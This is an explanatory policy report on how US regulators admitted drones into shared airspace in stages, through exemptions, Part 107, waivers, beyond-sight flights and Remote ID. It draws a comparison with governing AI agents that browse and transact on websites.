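# Staged admission of drones into shared airspace as a model for governing AI agents online

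## Shared airspace, uncrewed aircraft and AI agents

Since 2012, aviation regulators have been letting drones into airspace used by crewed aircraft in stages. A drone is an uncrewed aircraft, flown remotely or by its own software. A regulator first permits a few named operators to make a narrow kind of flight under fixed conditions, then widens the permission as evidence of safe operation builds up. The main cases are the United States and Europe.

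Staged admission might also be used to govern AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software, such as browsing, buying or writing code, with little step-by-step human direction. They work on shared digital infrastructure, including websites, interfaces, payment systems, accounts and code repositories, that many parties use and no single agent's owner controls. Like low-altitude airspace, this infrastructure already had many users before the newcomers arrived. However, a drone may not take off until a regulator has permitted the flight, whereas an AI agent may generally go anywhere a website has not blocked it.

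### How crewed aircraft share the sky

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, sorts airspace into lettered classes, and a pilot's obligations depend on the class. *ENR 1.4 ATS Airspace Classification*, an FAA reference text for pilots, describes the classes. Classes A to E are controlled, meaning that air traffic controllers provide some service there. Class G, the remaining airspace, is uncontrolled.

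Class A begins at 18,000 feet, and aircraft there normally fly under instrument rules. The pilot files a flight plan, obtains a clearance and relies on controllers to keep aircraft apart. Class B surrounds the busiest airports, generally from the ground to 10,000 feet. Every aircraft needs a clearance to enter and must carry a two-way radio, a transponder that reports its altitude to radar, and ADS-B Out, which broadcasts its GPS position. Classes C and D surround other airports with control towers, and pilots must make radio contact before entering but don't need a clearance. In Class E, controllers separate aircraft flying under instrument rules but not those whose pilots navigate by sight.

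These airspace classes are based on the density and complexity of traffic, among other factors, and where two classes overlap, the stricter rules apply. Aviation therefore had a graded system of entry, with more equipment and supervision where more could go wrong, long before drones had to be considered.

Pilots also have a duty older than the airspace classes. *§ 91.113 Right-of-way rules* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, requires anyone operating an aircraft to keep watch, weather permitting, "so as to see and avoid other aircraft". The duty applies in both instrument and visual flight, and the FAA warns pilots that help from controllers in Class B or C does not relieve them of it. The right-of-way rules depend on pilots being able to see each other. When two aircraft of the same category converge, the one on the right has priority. When they meet head-on,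 both turn right. Powered aircraft give way to gliders, and gliders to balloons.

Pilots still need to watch for other aircraft by eye because some do not signal their presence electronically. An aircraft built without an engine-driven electrical system may fly without a transponder or ADS-B Out even within 30 nautical miles of a major airport, if it stays out of Class A, B and C airspace and below a set ceiling.

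A drone has no pilot aboard to see and avoid other aircraft. When the FAA (2016) issued Part 107, its first general rule for small drones, it traced "see and avoid" to regulations about a pilot looking out of the aircraft during flight. Those regulations did not provide for technology as a substitute for the pilot's vision, and the agency concluded that a small drone could not comply. It also identified a second hazard specific to uncrewed flight: if the radio link fails, the person on the ground may lose control of the drone. But a small drone weighs less than 55 pounds, compared with 1,300 to 6,000 pounds for a typical light aircraft, so a crash is likely to do much less harm to people below. These two hazards and the lower weight explain why the first permissions favoured light drones within their operator's sight. The operator could not see what a pilot on board would see, but could at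 least watch the surrounding sky from the ground.

### Forbidden unless permitted

The FAA could admit drones in stages because it had the legal power to keep them out. Federal law counts a drone as an aircraft. With some exceptions, a civil aircraft must be registered to fly, and to fly in air commerce it also needs an airworthiness certificate and a certificated pilot. Courts read "air commerce" very broadly. In 2016 the FAA acknowledged that it had designed its certification processes for crewed aircraft. A commercial pilot's certificate, for example, required at least 250 hours of flight time, much of it irrelevant to flying a small drone. These processes were a poor fit for nearly every small drone, and only Congress or the FAA could create another route.

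In *Unmanned Aircraft Operations in the National Airspace System* (2007), the FAA set out the default rule that nobody may fly a drone in national airspace "without specific authority". Public bodies, chiefly the armed forces, could apply for certificates covering particular operations, and the agency had issued more than 50 in two years. Companies could apply for experimental airworthiness certificates, but the FAA had issued five, and none allowed paid work. Hobbyists had a page of guidance from 1981, and the agency recognised that some businesses might be flying under it, mistakenly believing it covered them. The FAA repeated the policy seven years later in *N JO 7210.873 Unmanned Aircraft Operations* (July 2014).

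Those businesses show that a prohibition has to be enforced. It still gives the regulator bargaining power. An operator that wants to fly must describe the flight, accept conditions and often supply data, and the regulator can decline to take the next step if it dislikes what it learns from the last one.

### "Crawl-walk-run"

Congress first charged the FAA with integrating drones in 2012, and in *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations* the agency describes its approach since then as "phased, incremental". The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) goes further, stating that "the key to effective drone integration was incremental implementation". According to the report, small early operations under a "crawl-walk-run approach" provided data without disrupting the rest of aviation. Its timeline starts with the first exemptions in 2014, followed by registration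 of small drones in 2015; Part 107 in 2016; rules on night flight, flight over people and electronic identification in 2021; and exemptions for flight beyond the operator's sight in 2023. A general rule for flight beyond the operator's sight would come next. It was still under White House review on 3 December 2026, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

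This is the FAA's account of its own success, in a document that promotes its next plan. The document lists milestones but gives no accident rates and no example of a specific limit that the FAA relaxed because of specific data. The FAA's reasoning from 2016 is more specific about how the agency would learn. It expected the lowest-risk flights to provide experience for judging riskier ones, and it planned to compare the safety conditions attached to individual waivers with accident reports and its inspectors' observations.

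Commenters criticized that plan over both delay and safety. Amazon and several farm bureaus were among those concerned about the incremental approach, and critics argued that leaving flights beyond the operator's sight to a future rule would also postpone their benefits. The Coalition of Airline Pilots Associations objected to lower safety standards "in the name of expedience" and wanted a framework that could handle aircraft of every size, up to remotely piloted airliners. The FAA went ahead with the low-risk flights and added waivers for operators who could show that they could safely do more. The complaint about delay has proved the stronger of the two, because the general rule for flights beyond the operator's sight was still not final ten years later.

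The strategy report also includes plans for the crewed aircraft already using the airspace. The FAA wants to move away from a system that "accommodates the least equipped users" and to give all aircraft electronic awareness of one another, in place of "looking out of plexiglass windows". Admitting drones, which could not meet the old duty to watch for other aircraft by eye, may lead to a new electronic requirement for crewed aircraft.

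### AI agents on the open web

Researchers have not settled on a definition of an AI agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, required an agent to work with little human oversight, pursue complex goals by breaking them into parts, change its surroundings through software tools, and handle loosely specified or unfamiliar tasks. The practical test was whether a system could reliably make at least three tool calls on its own and had write access to a computer. The products that passed were chat applications with tools (such as Claude Code), browser agents (such as Perplexity's Comet), and tools for building automated office workflows (such as Microsoft Copilot Studio). By default, most did not disclose to users or third parties that they were AI.

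The largest arrival since that survey is Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in the United States on 8 September 2026. It runs its own browser and can fill in forms, book travel and pay at a checkout. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people had set up a Muse agent by late October. On websites that the security company HUMAN protects, agent traffic in October was 2.6 times its September level. Of the agents' requests, 85% went to product and search pages, and 1.9% reached a checkout. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that another security company, DataDome, counted 12.5 million requests from agent-driven browsers in August and 58.2 million in September. In a sample of Muse's requests, 8.9% went to sensitive pages such as logins, payments, shopping carts and forms, and most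 of those went to forms.

Both companies sell protection against bots, and growth rates can be high when the starting number is near zero. Packer (2026) also sells a detection service but reports a low figure in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*. Agents using a real browser on a person's behalf made up 0.2% of 9.8 million visitors over 30 days, while bots of all kinds made up 44%. The sample came from a few dozen customers, so the exact share is unreliable, but the order of magnitude is probably right. What agents do may matter more than how many there are. Packer cites an analysis by Microsoft Clarity, a web analytics service, in which a quarter of agent sessions reached a checkout and a fifth submitted a form. That is far above HUMAN's 1.9%, but HUMAN counts requests, and a single session can contain many.

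Nobody licenses these agents before they go online. Public websites send their pages to anyone who asks by default, so most of the policing falls to site owners. Their traditional tool is robots.txt, a file dating from 1994 that lists what automated visitors may read. Compliance is voluntary. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) counts robots.txt among the web's successes but finds it too crude to express how and when an AI agent may interact with a site. AI companies also disagree about whether it binds them. OpenAI says the rules "may not apply" when a person started the visit, according to *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026). Anthropic says that its bots respect the file and makes no such exception.

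Site owners can also refuse to serve the page. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, requested pages from the 10,000 most popular sites as an ordinary Chrome browser and, at nearly the same moment, as ChatGPT-User, the name OpenAI's page-fetching service uses. The requests differed only in that name. The self-declared agent received the same page on 74% of sites, a different page on 5% and a refusal on 21%. By comparison, 5.7% of sites refused an unknown research bot, and 0.5% refused a visitor calling itself Firefox. The refusals came from a few intermediaries, companies that deliver and protect pages for many sites. In 88% of the refusals of such fetchers, the site's robots.txt had no corresponding rule.

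These tests covered reading. Pogorelec points out that an agent that fills in forms through a regular browser, without a bot's name, avoids name-based controls. The incentive to disclose is therefore nearly the reverse of aviation's. A drone operator gains access by disclosing more, while the operator of an AI agent can lose access by naming it honestly, unless the agent can also prove who sent it, which is the purpose of agent IDs.

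### The comparison and its tests

Matt Pearl and Kuhu Badgi came close to making this comparison in *Beyond Line of Sight*, published in August 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. They see the pending US drone rule as a possible "model for other autonomous systems" and an early test of whether the country can regulate such systems on shared infrastructure at scale. They reason that safety at low altitude will come to depend on a network of software, people and data services as well as on each aircraft's reliability, and that other autonomous systems will need similar networks.

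Pearl and Badgi do not discuss AI agents online, and taking their argument there is a further step. Part of it travels easily, since intermediaries already stand between agents and a great many websites. The harder part is authority. A site owner can keep an agent off one site, but no one holds the FAA's power to keep it off all of them until its operator has shown that it is safe. The comparison then comes down to whether staged permission can work without that power, or whether someone could acquire enough of it. Five questions, put to each case in the air and online, help to tell:

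1. Who grants entry? For US airspace it is one federal agency. Online it may be a site owner, an intermediary, the company that supplies the agent, or nobody.
2. What must the newcomer disclose, and to whom?
3. Which limits apply at the start? For a drone these have been matters such as weight, height and distance from people. For an AI agent they might be the pages it may open, the sums it may spend or the changes it may make without asking.
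4. What evidence widens those limits, and who collects it?
5. What happens to those who ignore the rules, including those who never asked for permission?

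## United States exemptions and waivers: how exceptions became rules

In 2012, Congress ordered the admission of civil drones and provided for the years before a general rule existed. Section 332 of the FAA Modernization and Reform Act required the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, to draw up a comprehensive plan and then a rule for small drones. Section 333 required the department to decide whether some drones could fly safely before that work was complete, and whether they needed an airworthiness certificate. Judge Garland (2018), in *John A. Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration*, quotes the factors Congress listed: size, weight, speed, operational capability, closeness to airports and populated areas, and whether the drone stayed within its operator's sight. Most of the limits the FAA later set for small drones correspond to these factors.

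### The first exemptions

On 25 September 2014 the FAA exempted six film and television production companies from rules on general flight, pilot certificates, manuals, maintenance and equipment. According to the Department of Transportation's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Foxx Announces FAA Exemptions for Commercial UAS* (2014), each company had to show that its flights would not adversely affect safety, or would be at least as safe as flights under those rules. The department also found that the companies' drones did not need airworthiness certificates.

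The companies proposed most of the conditions themselves. Their operators would hold private pilot certificates, keep the drone in sight and fly only over the "sterile area" of a film set. The FAA accepted these terms, added an inspection before each flight and banned night flights. AVweb's *FAA Allows Limited Commercial UAS Operation* also mentions a ceiling of 400 feet. Operators had to report any accident or incident to the agency.

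Michael Huerta, then the FAA's administrator, called the exemptions a major step towards "safe and staged integration". He explained in *FAA Exemptions for Commercial UAS Movie and TV Production* that the night ban was open to review once the companies could describe additional safety controls. He also praised the Motion Picture Association of America for helping its members develop a standard safety manual and file identical petitions, and urged other trade associations to do the same. Seven companies had filed, and one was still answering the FAA's questions.

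### From petitions to templates

About 40 other petitions were already waiting, and the FAA's early reviews took up to 215 days. Before flying, an operator with an exemption also needed authorisation for a particular block of airspace, which could take another 60 days.

AviationPros' *It’s (a) Grand! FAA Passes 1,000 UAS Section 333* describes how the FAA removed both bottlenecks in the spring of 2015. In March the agency began giving exemption holders a "blanket" authorisation to fly anywhere in the country up to 200 feet (raised to 400 feet a year later), except near airports and in certain other areas. In April it introduced "summary grants", which let it rely on its earlier analysis when a petition resembled one it had already approved. Contractors checked each petition against a list, and FAA officials gave final approval. The number of exemptions granted each month rose from 34 in March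 to 314 in May.

General Aviation News (2016) reported that by April 2016 the FAA had received more than 15,000 petitions and approved more than 4,600. AUVSI, the drone industry's trade association, analysed the first 3,136 approvals. Aerial photography appeared in 2,557, real estate in 1,969 and aerial inspection in 1,671, and many holders listed several uses. The FAA's *Section 333 Authorizations Granted* has 5,541 entries, including ones for wedding photographers, surveyors and General Electric's research arm.

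At that volume the exemption had become a standard licence. A typical holder could fly below 400 feet, by day, within sight, and away from people and airports. Part 107 later set similar limits for everyone. The FAA had probably drafted those limits before it could learn much from the exemptions, since it published its proposed version of Part 107 in February 2015, five months after the first exemptions and before the summary grants began. Experience from the thousands of exempted operators could at most have confirmed or corrected that design.

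### Conditions that nobody checked

The exemptions could have confirmed something only if the FAA knew enough about the flights. *FAA Lacks a Risk-Based Oversight Process for Civil Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), an audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General, found that the FAA relied entirely on what applicants told it. The agency did not verify, before or after approval, that they met or understood the conditions. Its only record of an exemption holder's location was a mailing address, often that of the lawyer who had filed the petition. One operator flew in 12 places across six states in a single month.

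Exemption holders had to send monthly activity reports giving the aircraft used, the location and any incidents. Staged permission needs this kind of evidence, but the reports went to the FAA's air traffic branch, which did not routinely analyse them or pass them to the branch that employs safety inspectors. For four months, one operator's reports indicated that he was flying without a registration number on his drone and at night, which his exemption forbade. An inspector found out only by requesting the reports after someone complained.

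The consequences of a violation could be mild. In one of the auditors' examples, an approved operator flew one mile from a major airport, although his exemption required a formal agreement with any airport within five nautical miles. He explained that he had not read and understood his exemption, and the FAA sent him a warning letter. The auditors visited only four of the FAA's 77 field offices, chosen because they were busy with drones, so their examples cannot show how common violations were.

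The FAA's policy was to educate drone operators before punishing them. By April 2016 it had sent at least 625 educational letters and opened 30 enforcement actions. It had closed 18 of the actions and collected $22,805. In one open case, it was proposing a $1.9 million penalty for 47 unauthorised flights. Reports of drones, mostly from pilots, rose from 238 in 2014 to more than 1,100 in 2015. In 4% of the reports that auditors analysed, the pilot of a crewed aircraft had taken evasive action or declared a near miss. The FAA had not verified these reports. It often couldn't identify the operator, because its radar did not detect small drones and they could take off from almost anywhere.

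The FAA agreed with all six of the auditors' recommendations but asked to close four immediately, saying it had already carried them out. It argued, for instance, that its oversight plan for crewed aircraft would also work for drones. The auditors were not persuaded. They asked how inspectors would choose which operators to visit and pointed out that field offices would not receive drone data until November 2017.

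### Registration and the hobbyists

Most drones flew outside the exemption system. Section 333 exemptions were for commercial operators, while hobbyists followed voluntary guidelines. In December 2015 the FAA ordered owners of small drones weighing more than 0.55 pounds (250 grams), including hobbyists, to register. They had to supply their names and addresses, pay $5 and mark each drone with an identifying number. Those who failed to register faced fines and up to three years in prison. Within a year the FAA had more than 500,000 registrations, compared with about 5,500 exemptions.

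John Taylor, a model aircraft hobbyist near Washington, challenged the registration rule in court. He argued that it violated Section 336 of the 2012 Act, which said the FAA "may not promulgate any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft". The FAA replied that the law had always required aircraft to be registered, and that it was only ending its past leniency towards hobbyists. Writing for a unanimous court in *John A. Taylor v. Michael P. Huerta*, Judge Kavanaugh (2017) rejected that argument because the rule imposed a new process, fees and penalties on people who had never had to deal with the FAA. Even if the rule improved safety, the statute prohibited it. The court struck down registration for model aircraft but left it in place for other small drones.

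Congress restored the registration rule in a defence bill before the end of the year. Taylor had filed a separate challenge to Part 107 in August 2016, and he lost it in July 2018. Garland held that Section 336 protected only hobbyists who met five conditions, such as following a community organisation's safety guidelines and giving way to crewed aircraft, and that the FAA could regulate the rest. Congress repealed Section 336 the same year.

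These cases show that the FAA had the power to keep businesses' drones out of the airspace, but had to wait for Congress before it had that power over hobbyists. Registration also had a practical weakness, since a number painted on a drone is of little use to anyone who cannot get hold of the drone. The FAA later addressed this with Remote ID, an electronic broadcast of the drone's identity and position.

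### Part 107: a general permission with a list of exceptions

Part 107 took effect on 29 August 2016. Operators within its limits no longer needed to petition the FAA or obtain an airworthiness certificate. They needed a remote pilot certificate instead of a private pilot's certificate, and newcomers had to pass an aeronautical knowledge test to get one. The test closed one of the gaps the auditors had found, which was that the FAA had never checked whether exemption holders understood the conditions of their exemptions.

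The main limits, and the ways around them at the end of 2026, are as follows.

| Subject | Limit set in 2016 | How an operator may go beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | Under 55 pounds, including payload | Exemption, or a Section 927 waiver |
| Height | 400 feet above the ground, or above a structure if the drone stays within 400 feet of it | Waiver |
| Speed | 100 miles per hour | Waiver |
| Time of day | Daylight, or twilight with anti-collision lights | General permission since 2021, with lights and training |
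| People below | No flight over anyone outside the operation, unless sheltered | General permission since 2021 for four categories of drone; waiver for others |
| Sight | The operator must be able to see the drone | Waiver, or an exemption for paid delivery |
| Drones per pilot | One at a time | Waiver |

Part 107 also requires drones to give way to all other aircraft and operators to watch the sky for them. Operators need permission to enter the airspace near airports with control towers. They may not fly a drone from a moving vehicle except over a sparsely populated area, though Purdue University's guide for applicants lists this limit as one that can be waived.

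To grant a waiver, the FAA must find that the proposed flight can be conducted safely under the waiver's terms. The applicant submits a safety justification describing the operation, its hazards and the measures that would reduce them. For an exemption, the petitioner must also show that the relief would benefit the public as a whole, and the FAA gives notice of the petition and invites comments.

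Applications came in quickly. The Flight Safety Foundation, an independent safety organisation, reported an early count of more than 1,000 since August 2016, and 300 approvals. It also quoted the Inspector General's concern that approvals should not face "prolonged delays", especially for flights the FAA already considered low-risk.

### Night flight and flight over people

Night flight is the clearest example of an exception that became a rule. In 2014 the FAA forbade it but invited operators to propose safeguards. From 2016 operators could seek a waiver. Since 2021 anyone with a remote pilot certificate may fly at night on two conditions, according to *Drones* (2023) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The pilot must have passed a knowledge test or completed training after 6 April 2021, and the drone must carry a flashing anti-collision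 light visible for at least three miles.

Flight over people needed a more elaborate solution, because the danger depends on the drone. The 2021 rule sorts drones into four categories:

- Category 1 drones weigh no more than 0.55 pounds and have no exposed rotating parts that could cut skin.
- Category 2 drones may be heavier but must not cause an injury as severe as a rigid object would by transferring 11 foot-pounds of energy to a person. They too must have no exposed parts that could cut skin.
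- Category 3 drones have a limit of 25 foot-pounds. They may not fly over open-air gatherings. They may fly over other people only at a closed site where everyone knows about the flight, or while passing overhead without lingering.
- Category 4 drones have an airworthiness certificate, as a crewed aircraft would.

A foot-pound is the energy that a one-pound weight gains by falling one foot, so the thresholds correspond to a hard one-pound object dropped from 11 feet and from 25 feet. Because the thresholds limit injury rather than the drone's own energy, a drone that crumples on impact may carry more than 11 foot-pounds and still qualify for Category 2. The rule also shifts the burden of proof from operators, who each had to argue for a waiver that their own flights were safe, to manufacturers, who can demonstrate compliance for a whole model. Their customers then need only stay within the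 limits of the category. Operators whose drones fit none of the categories can still apply for a waiver.

It is less clear how much the waivers contributed to the 2021 rule. A large number of safe night flights under waiver would have been good evidence for allowing night flight generally. But GAO found in 2023 that the FAA had no formal, documented process for drawing lessons from its waivers, so any lessons used in writing the rule were passed on informally. The rule may owe as much to the kind of safeguards that night flight and flight over people require. A regulator can specify a light, a training course and an impact test once for everybody.

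### Flight beyond the operator's sight

Flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), however, still required case-by-case approval in December 2025. By then the FAA had approved more than 1,000 BVLOS waivers for companies, public safety organisations and individuals, according to GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026). It planned to keep deciding each application separately until it had a final rule. For comparison, the agency had forecast a US commercial fleet of more than a million drones by the end of 2025, although a single waiver can cover many flights.

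Above all, an applicant must explain how it will detect and avoid other aircraft when nobody is watching the drone. Most approved waivers rely on ADS-B In, a receiver on the drone or on the ground that picks up the positions broadcast by crewed aircraft. The operator or automated software then steers the drone away. Companies told GAO that they can detect an approaching aircraft a few miles off, which leaves time to change course. Crewed aircraft generally cannot detect drones the same way, because the FAA bars most drones from broadcasting on ADS-B, partly out of concern that so many transmitters could saturate the frequency.

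An ADS-B receiver cannot detect aircraft that do not transmit. Gliders, balloons, crop dusters and some helicopters may fly without ADS-B Out, often below 500 feet, where drones also fly. Some military and police aircraft fly with it switched off, and hills can block the signal at low altitude. Groups representing private pilots therefore want drones to carry a second means of detection. The FAA has approved cameras, microphones and ground radar, each for at least one operator. Cameras confuse aircraft with birds, microphones pick up wind and traffic, and ground radar limits the operator to one place. One drone company argued that extra equipment could reduce safety, since a heavier drone does more damage in a collision.

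Much of the difference between night flight and flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) probably arises because BVLOS risk varies more by location. A flashing light works in much the same way wherever the drone goes, but the risk of flying out of sight depends on which other aircraft use the airspace and whether they broadcast their position. A method that is adequate over one town may be inadequate over a valley full of crop dusters. Evidence from one BVLOS waiver is therefore a poor guide to the next, and a general rule has to deal with crewed aircraft as well as drones.

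The FAA's procedures made matters worse. More than half of the 15 industry groups that GAO interviewed for its 2023 report said the agency had not made clear what it looked for in applications for advanced flights. Some described long reviews and conflicting answers from different offices. According to DroneXL (2026), Amazon and Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery company, have both complained that the waiver system holds back growth.

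Congress has tried to shorten the process by using precedent, as the FAA did with summary grants in 2015. A provision of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *49 U.S.C. Chapter 448*, calls for a review process to modify or renew waivers for operations "substantially similar in all material facts" to ones the FAA has already approved.

### Delivery companies as air carriers

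Part 107 lets a company carry other people's goods for payment within the operator's sight, but the FAA cannot waive the sight requirement for these deliveries. A company that wants to deliver farther must become an air carrier under Part 135, which also governs charter and commuter airlines. It then needs exemptions from the rules that assume a pilot on board.

In 2018 Congress replaced Section 333 with a similar provision, Section 44807, which became the legal basis for those exemptions. It still allows the FAA to authorise flights without airworthiness or pilot certificates, based on an assessment of risk, and the agency has used it extensively for drones that do not fit its standing rules.

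The FAA's *Drone Normalization* (2026) timeline lists seven drone companies certified as air carriers, including one added in 2025, and more than 2,000 agricultural drone operators. It makes sense that the FAA has been slower to admit delivery companies, because they fly to people's homes, while crop sprayers fly over farmland, where there are few people a drone could hit. As a result, only a handful of firms can supply evidence about long-distance delivery.

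### Test sites, pilot programmes and BEYOND

The FAA also set up programmes mainly to produce evidence. Companies and public bodies can develop and try out drones at its test sites. In January 2026 the Department of Transportation (2026) announced two more sites, in the Choctaw Nation of Oklahoma and in Indiana, the first additions in nearly a decade. From 2017 to 2020, state, local and tribal governments worked with companies to test drones in ordinary communities under the Integration Pilot Program.

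BEYOND succeeded the pilot programme in October 2020, with eight lead participants, including the Choctaw Nation, three state transportation departments and the city of Reno. The participants tried delivering packages, supporting police and inspecting pipelines and power lines, while the FAA gathered residents' views on noise and privacy. DroneXL reports that they had logged 70,563 flights by the end of the first phase in 2025, 48,383 of them beyond the operator's sight.

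The second phase, announced on 27 August 2026, will add up to eight participants. An FAA official told Bloomberg that the agency wants to study larger drones carrying cargo to remote areas, longer flights and flights above 400 feet. *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (Daleo, 2026) also lists flights at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders, along with changes to the programme's performance measures. This is an example of staged permission, in which each round of flights is meant to answer questions that the previous one left open.

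A new round of testing has begun before the FAA has issued the rule that the previous round was supposed to inform. The Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Major Expansion of FAA BEYOND* (2026) credits the first phase with "critical real-world operational and safety data" for the coming BVLOS rule, but gives only flight totals, with no accident rate and no example of a provision that the data changed. DroneXL's editor, Haye Kesteloo, supports the expansion but thinks the industry has already supplied all the evidence the FAA needs for the rule. Flight counts alone cannot show whether he is right, because midair collisions are rare, and 48,000 flights without one would not establish that the risk was low enough for millions of flights.

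### What the FAA learned from its waivers

A waiver file records what an operator proposed, which safeguards the FAA accepted and which it refused. Comparing files would show which safeguards work and which questions keep recurring. When the FAA issued Part 107, it planned to make such comparisons.

In 2023 GAO assessed the FAA's waiver process and three test programmes against six steps: collecting information, analysing it, validating the lessons, documenting them, sharing them and applying them. The FAA did not follow these steps consistently. GAO recommended a formal process, the FAA agreed, and in April 2024 it adopted a written procedure covering all six.

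The procedure has proved harder to put into practice. In March 2026 FAA officials told GAO that a support centre analyses lessons that applicants volunteer through a website. Nearly ten years after Part 107, the agency was still not analysing the large body of data it held from its own waiver reviews. It has, however, begun using AI to process Part 107 waivers faster and with less labour.

In response to the related complaint that requirements were unclear, the FAA said it had improved its website, made a video and published a list of guiding questions for applicants. It had not written further BVLOS guidance because its staff were concentrating on the proposed rule. That is a reasonable use of limited staff if the rule arrives soon, but with each delay, more operators have to apply without that guidance.

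### Section 927: a new kind of waiver

While the BVLOS rule was pending, Congress gave the FAA another way to make exceptions. Section 927 of the 2024 Act allows it to waive aviation regulations for drones even where those regulations do not provide for waivers. The FAA's *Implementing Section 927 Waiver Process for Certain Unmanned Aircraft Operations* (2026), published on 1 April, explains how the agency will use this power. Applicants must meet the same safety standard as for an exemption, and the FAA will do the same safety analysis. But applicants no longer have to show that the flight would benefit the public, and the FAA need not ask for public comment.

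The FAA will consider such waivers in four situations: flights with little effect on the public, such as tests at a closed site; rare but valuable flights, such as disaster relief; new technologies and types of operation; and cases where a faster decision would itself help safety. The agency's example of the last is an operator hired for a concert on a fixed date, who needs time to train a crew after receiving permission. The agency asks for exemption petitions at least 120 days in advance, which may leave too little time to prepare.

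Under the notice, new technologies would receive a series of authorisations, each building on the last, because a single slow decision could not keep up with changes in the equipment. This is closer to staged permission than the one-off exemptions of 2014 were. It also removes the outside check of public comment on exemption petitions, which lets pilots, residents and competitors point out hazards that the applicant has missed. The FAA argues that the public would have little useful to add for some flights, which is plausible for a closed test site. It is less plausible for a new kind of operation over a town, where the FAA would be relying on its own ability to learn from one authorisation before granting the next.

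## Remote ID: making drones identify themselves

The FAA can enforce the conditions of an exemption or waiver only if someone can find out who is flying, and a registration number painted on the drone rarely makes that possible. In 2016 Congress told the FAA to develop standards for identifying drones and their operators at a distance, and then to issue regulations or guidance. The resulting rule, *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), added Part 89 to the aviation regulations. Most drones must now use Remote ID throughout every outdoor flight. The FAA compares the Remote ID broadcast to a licence plate.

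### What a drone broadcasts

Manufacturers have to build Remote ID into most new drones for the US market. Owners of older or home-made drones can attach a broadcast module instead. The two kinds of equipment send slightly different information.

| | Built-in Remote ID | Add-on module |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | The drone's serial number or, in principle, a temporary session ID | The module's serial number |
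| The drone | Latitude, longitude, altitude and velocity | The same |
| The operator's whereabouts | Latitude, longitude and altitude of the control station | Latitude, longitude and altitude of the take-off point |
| Time of the position reading | Yes | Yes |
| Emergency status, such as a low battery | Yes | No |

The difference in the third row matters to the police. Built-in equipment broadcasts the controller's current location, but the eCFR's *Minimum message elements broadcast by remote identification broadcast modules* requires modules to give the take-off point instead, so a pilot who launches from a car park and walks away is harder to find. Anyone flying with a module must also keep the drone in sight, which rules modules out for long-distance work.

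The drone must broadcast its message at least once a second, with a position no more than a second old, according to the copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal rules. The broadcast must use unlicensed radio frequencies that phones and tablets can receive, in practice Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Anyone nearby with a suitable app can read it, even without an internet connection.

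Much of the enforcement is in the equipment itself. A drone with built-in Remote ID must be unable to take off if its broadcast is not working. Under the eCFR's *Subpart B—Operating Requirement*, the pilot may not disable the equipment and must land as soon as practicable if the broadcast stops. Manufacturers declare to the FAA that their products comply, and by June 2024 the FAA had accepted more than 300 declarations. As with the categories for flight over people, the manufacturer handles most of the proof of compliance, so the owner of a compliant model only has to add its serial number to the registration.

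### Where drones may fly without it

Hobbyists who build their own aircraft and do not want to add electronics can fly without Remote ID at an FAA-recognised identification area, typically a club's grass field, a paved strip or part of a park. Both pilot and drone must stay inside the boundary, and the pilot must be able to see the drone. Only schools, universities and FAA-recognised community organisations may apply to set up such an area. The FAA added schools and universities after educators asked it to exempt teaching altogether.

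Part 89 does not cover flights indoors or inside netted enclosures, military drones, or recreational drones light enough not to need registration. The FAA can also authorise individual operators to fly without a broadcast. According to the FAA's *Remote Identification of Drones*, these authorisations are for research and testing compliance, and may also be available for drone light shows.

The FAA refused most of the other exemptions that commenters requested, including those for farmers, police forces, holders of remote pilot certificates and anyone flying in uncontrolled airspace. It reasoned that the need to identify an aircraft does not depend on the purpose of the flight. By contrast, it has relaxed operating limits for one kind of flight after another. Remote ID is much less useful if many lawful drones fly without it, because the police then have little reason to suspect a drone that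 isn't broadcasting.

### Serial numbers and session IDs

The broadcast does not contain the owner's name, but a serial number stays the same from flight to flight. A neighbour who once sees the pilot and notes the number can recognise that drone whenever it comes within range.

Session IDs would prevent this. FAA (2019), the proposed version of the rule, described them as random codes that a private company would assign for each flight. According to the proposal, as quoted in Defense Daily, the link between code and serial number "would not be available to the public" through the broadcast. A session ID would therefore be a pseudonym that hides the operator from onlookers and competitors, though the authorities could still trace it to the owner.

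The final rule kept session IDs as an option for drones with built-in equipment, but dropped the requirement to use the companies that would have issued them. In March 2025 the FAA still described session IDs as something operators may be able to use in the future. Until then, a compliant drone broadcasts a permanent identifier. Designers of agent IDs face the same choice between session and permanent identifiers. A permanent identifier would let site owners track an agent's behavior over time, but it could also let them track the person using it.

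### From internet reporting to broadcast only

The 2019 proposal would have required most drones to identify themselves both by broadcasting to people nearby and by reporting over the internet to a private service supplier. A second class of drone could have used the internet alone, but manufacturers would have had to prevent it from flying more than 400 feet from its control station. Suppliers would have worked for the FAA without payment, passing the data on and storing it for six months.

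Most objections in the roughly 53,000 public comments concerned the internet requirement. Rural operators pointed out that some of the safest places to fly, with few people below and little air traffic, have no mobile coverage. Commenters estimated that adding a drone to a data plan would cost $30 to $70 a month. Emergency services worried that a cyberattack on the suppliers could ground drones across the country. The American Civil Liberties Union thought the requirement had too little benefit to justify the cost and loss of privacy, and that a broadcast was enough to identify hostile drones.

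Supporters of internet reporting included AT&T, Qualcomm and AirMap, a company that provided drone traffic services. They argued that a network could authenticate drones more reliably, work at any distance and help coordinate traffic. It could also give the police more information than it gave the public.

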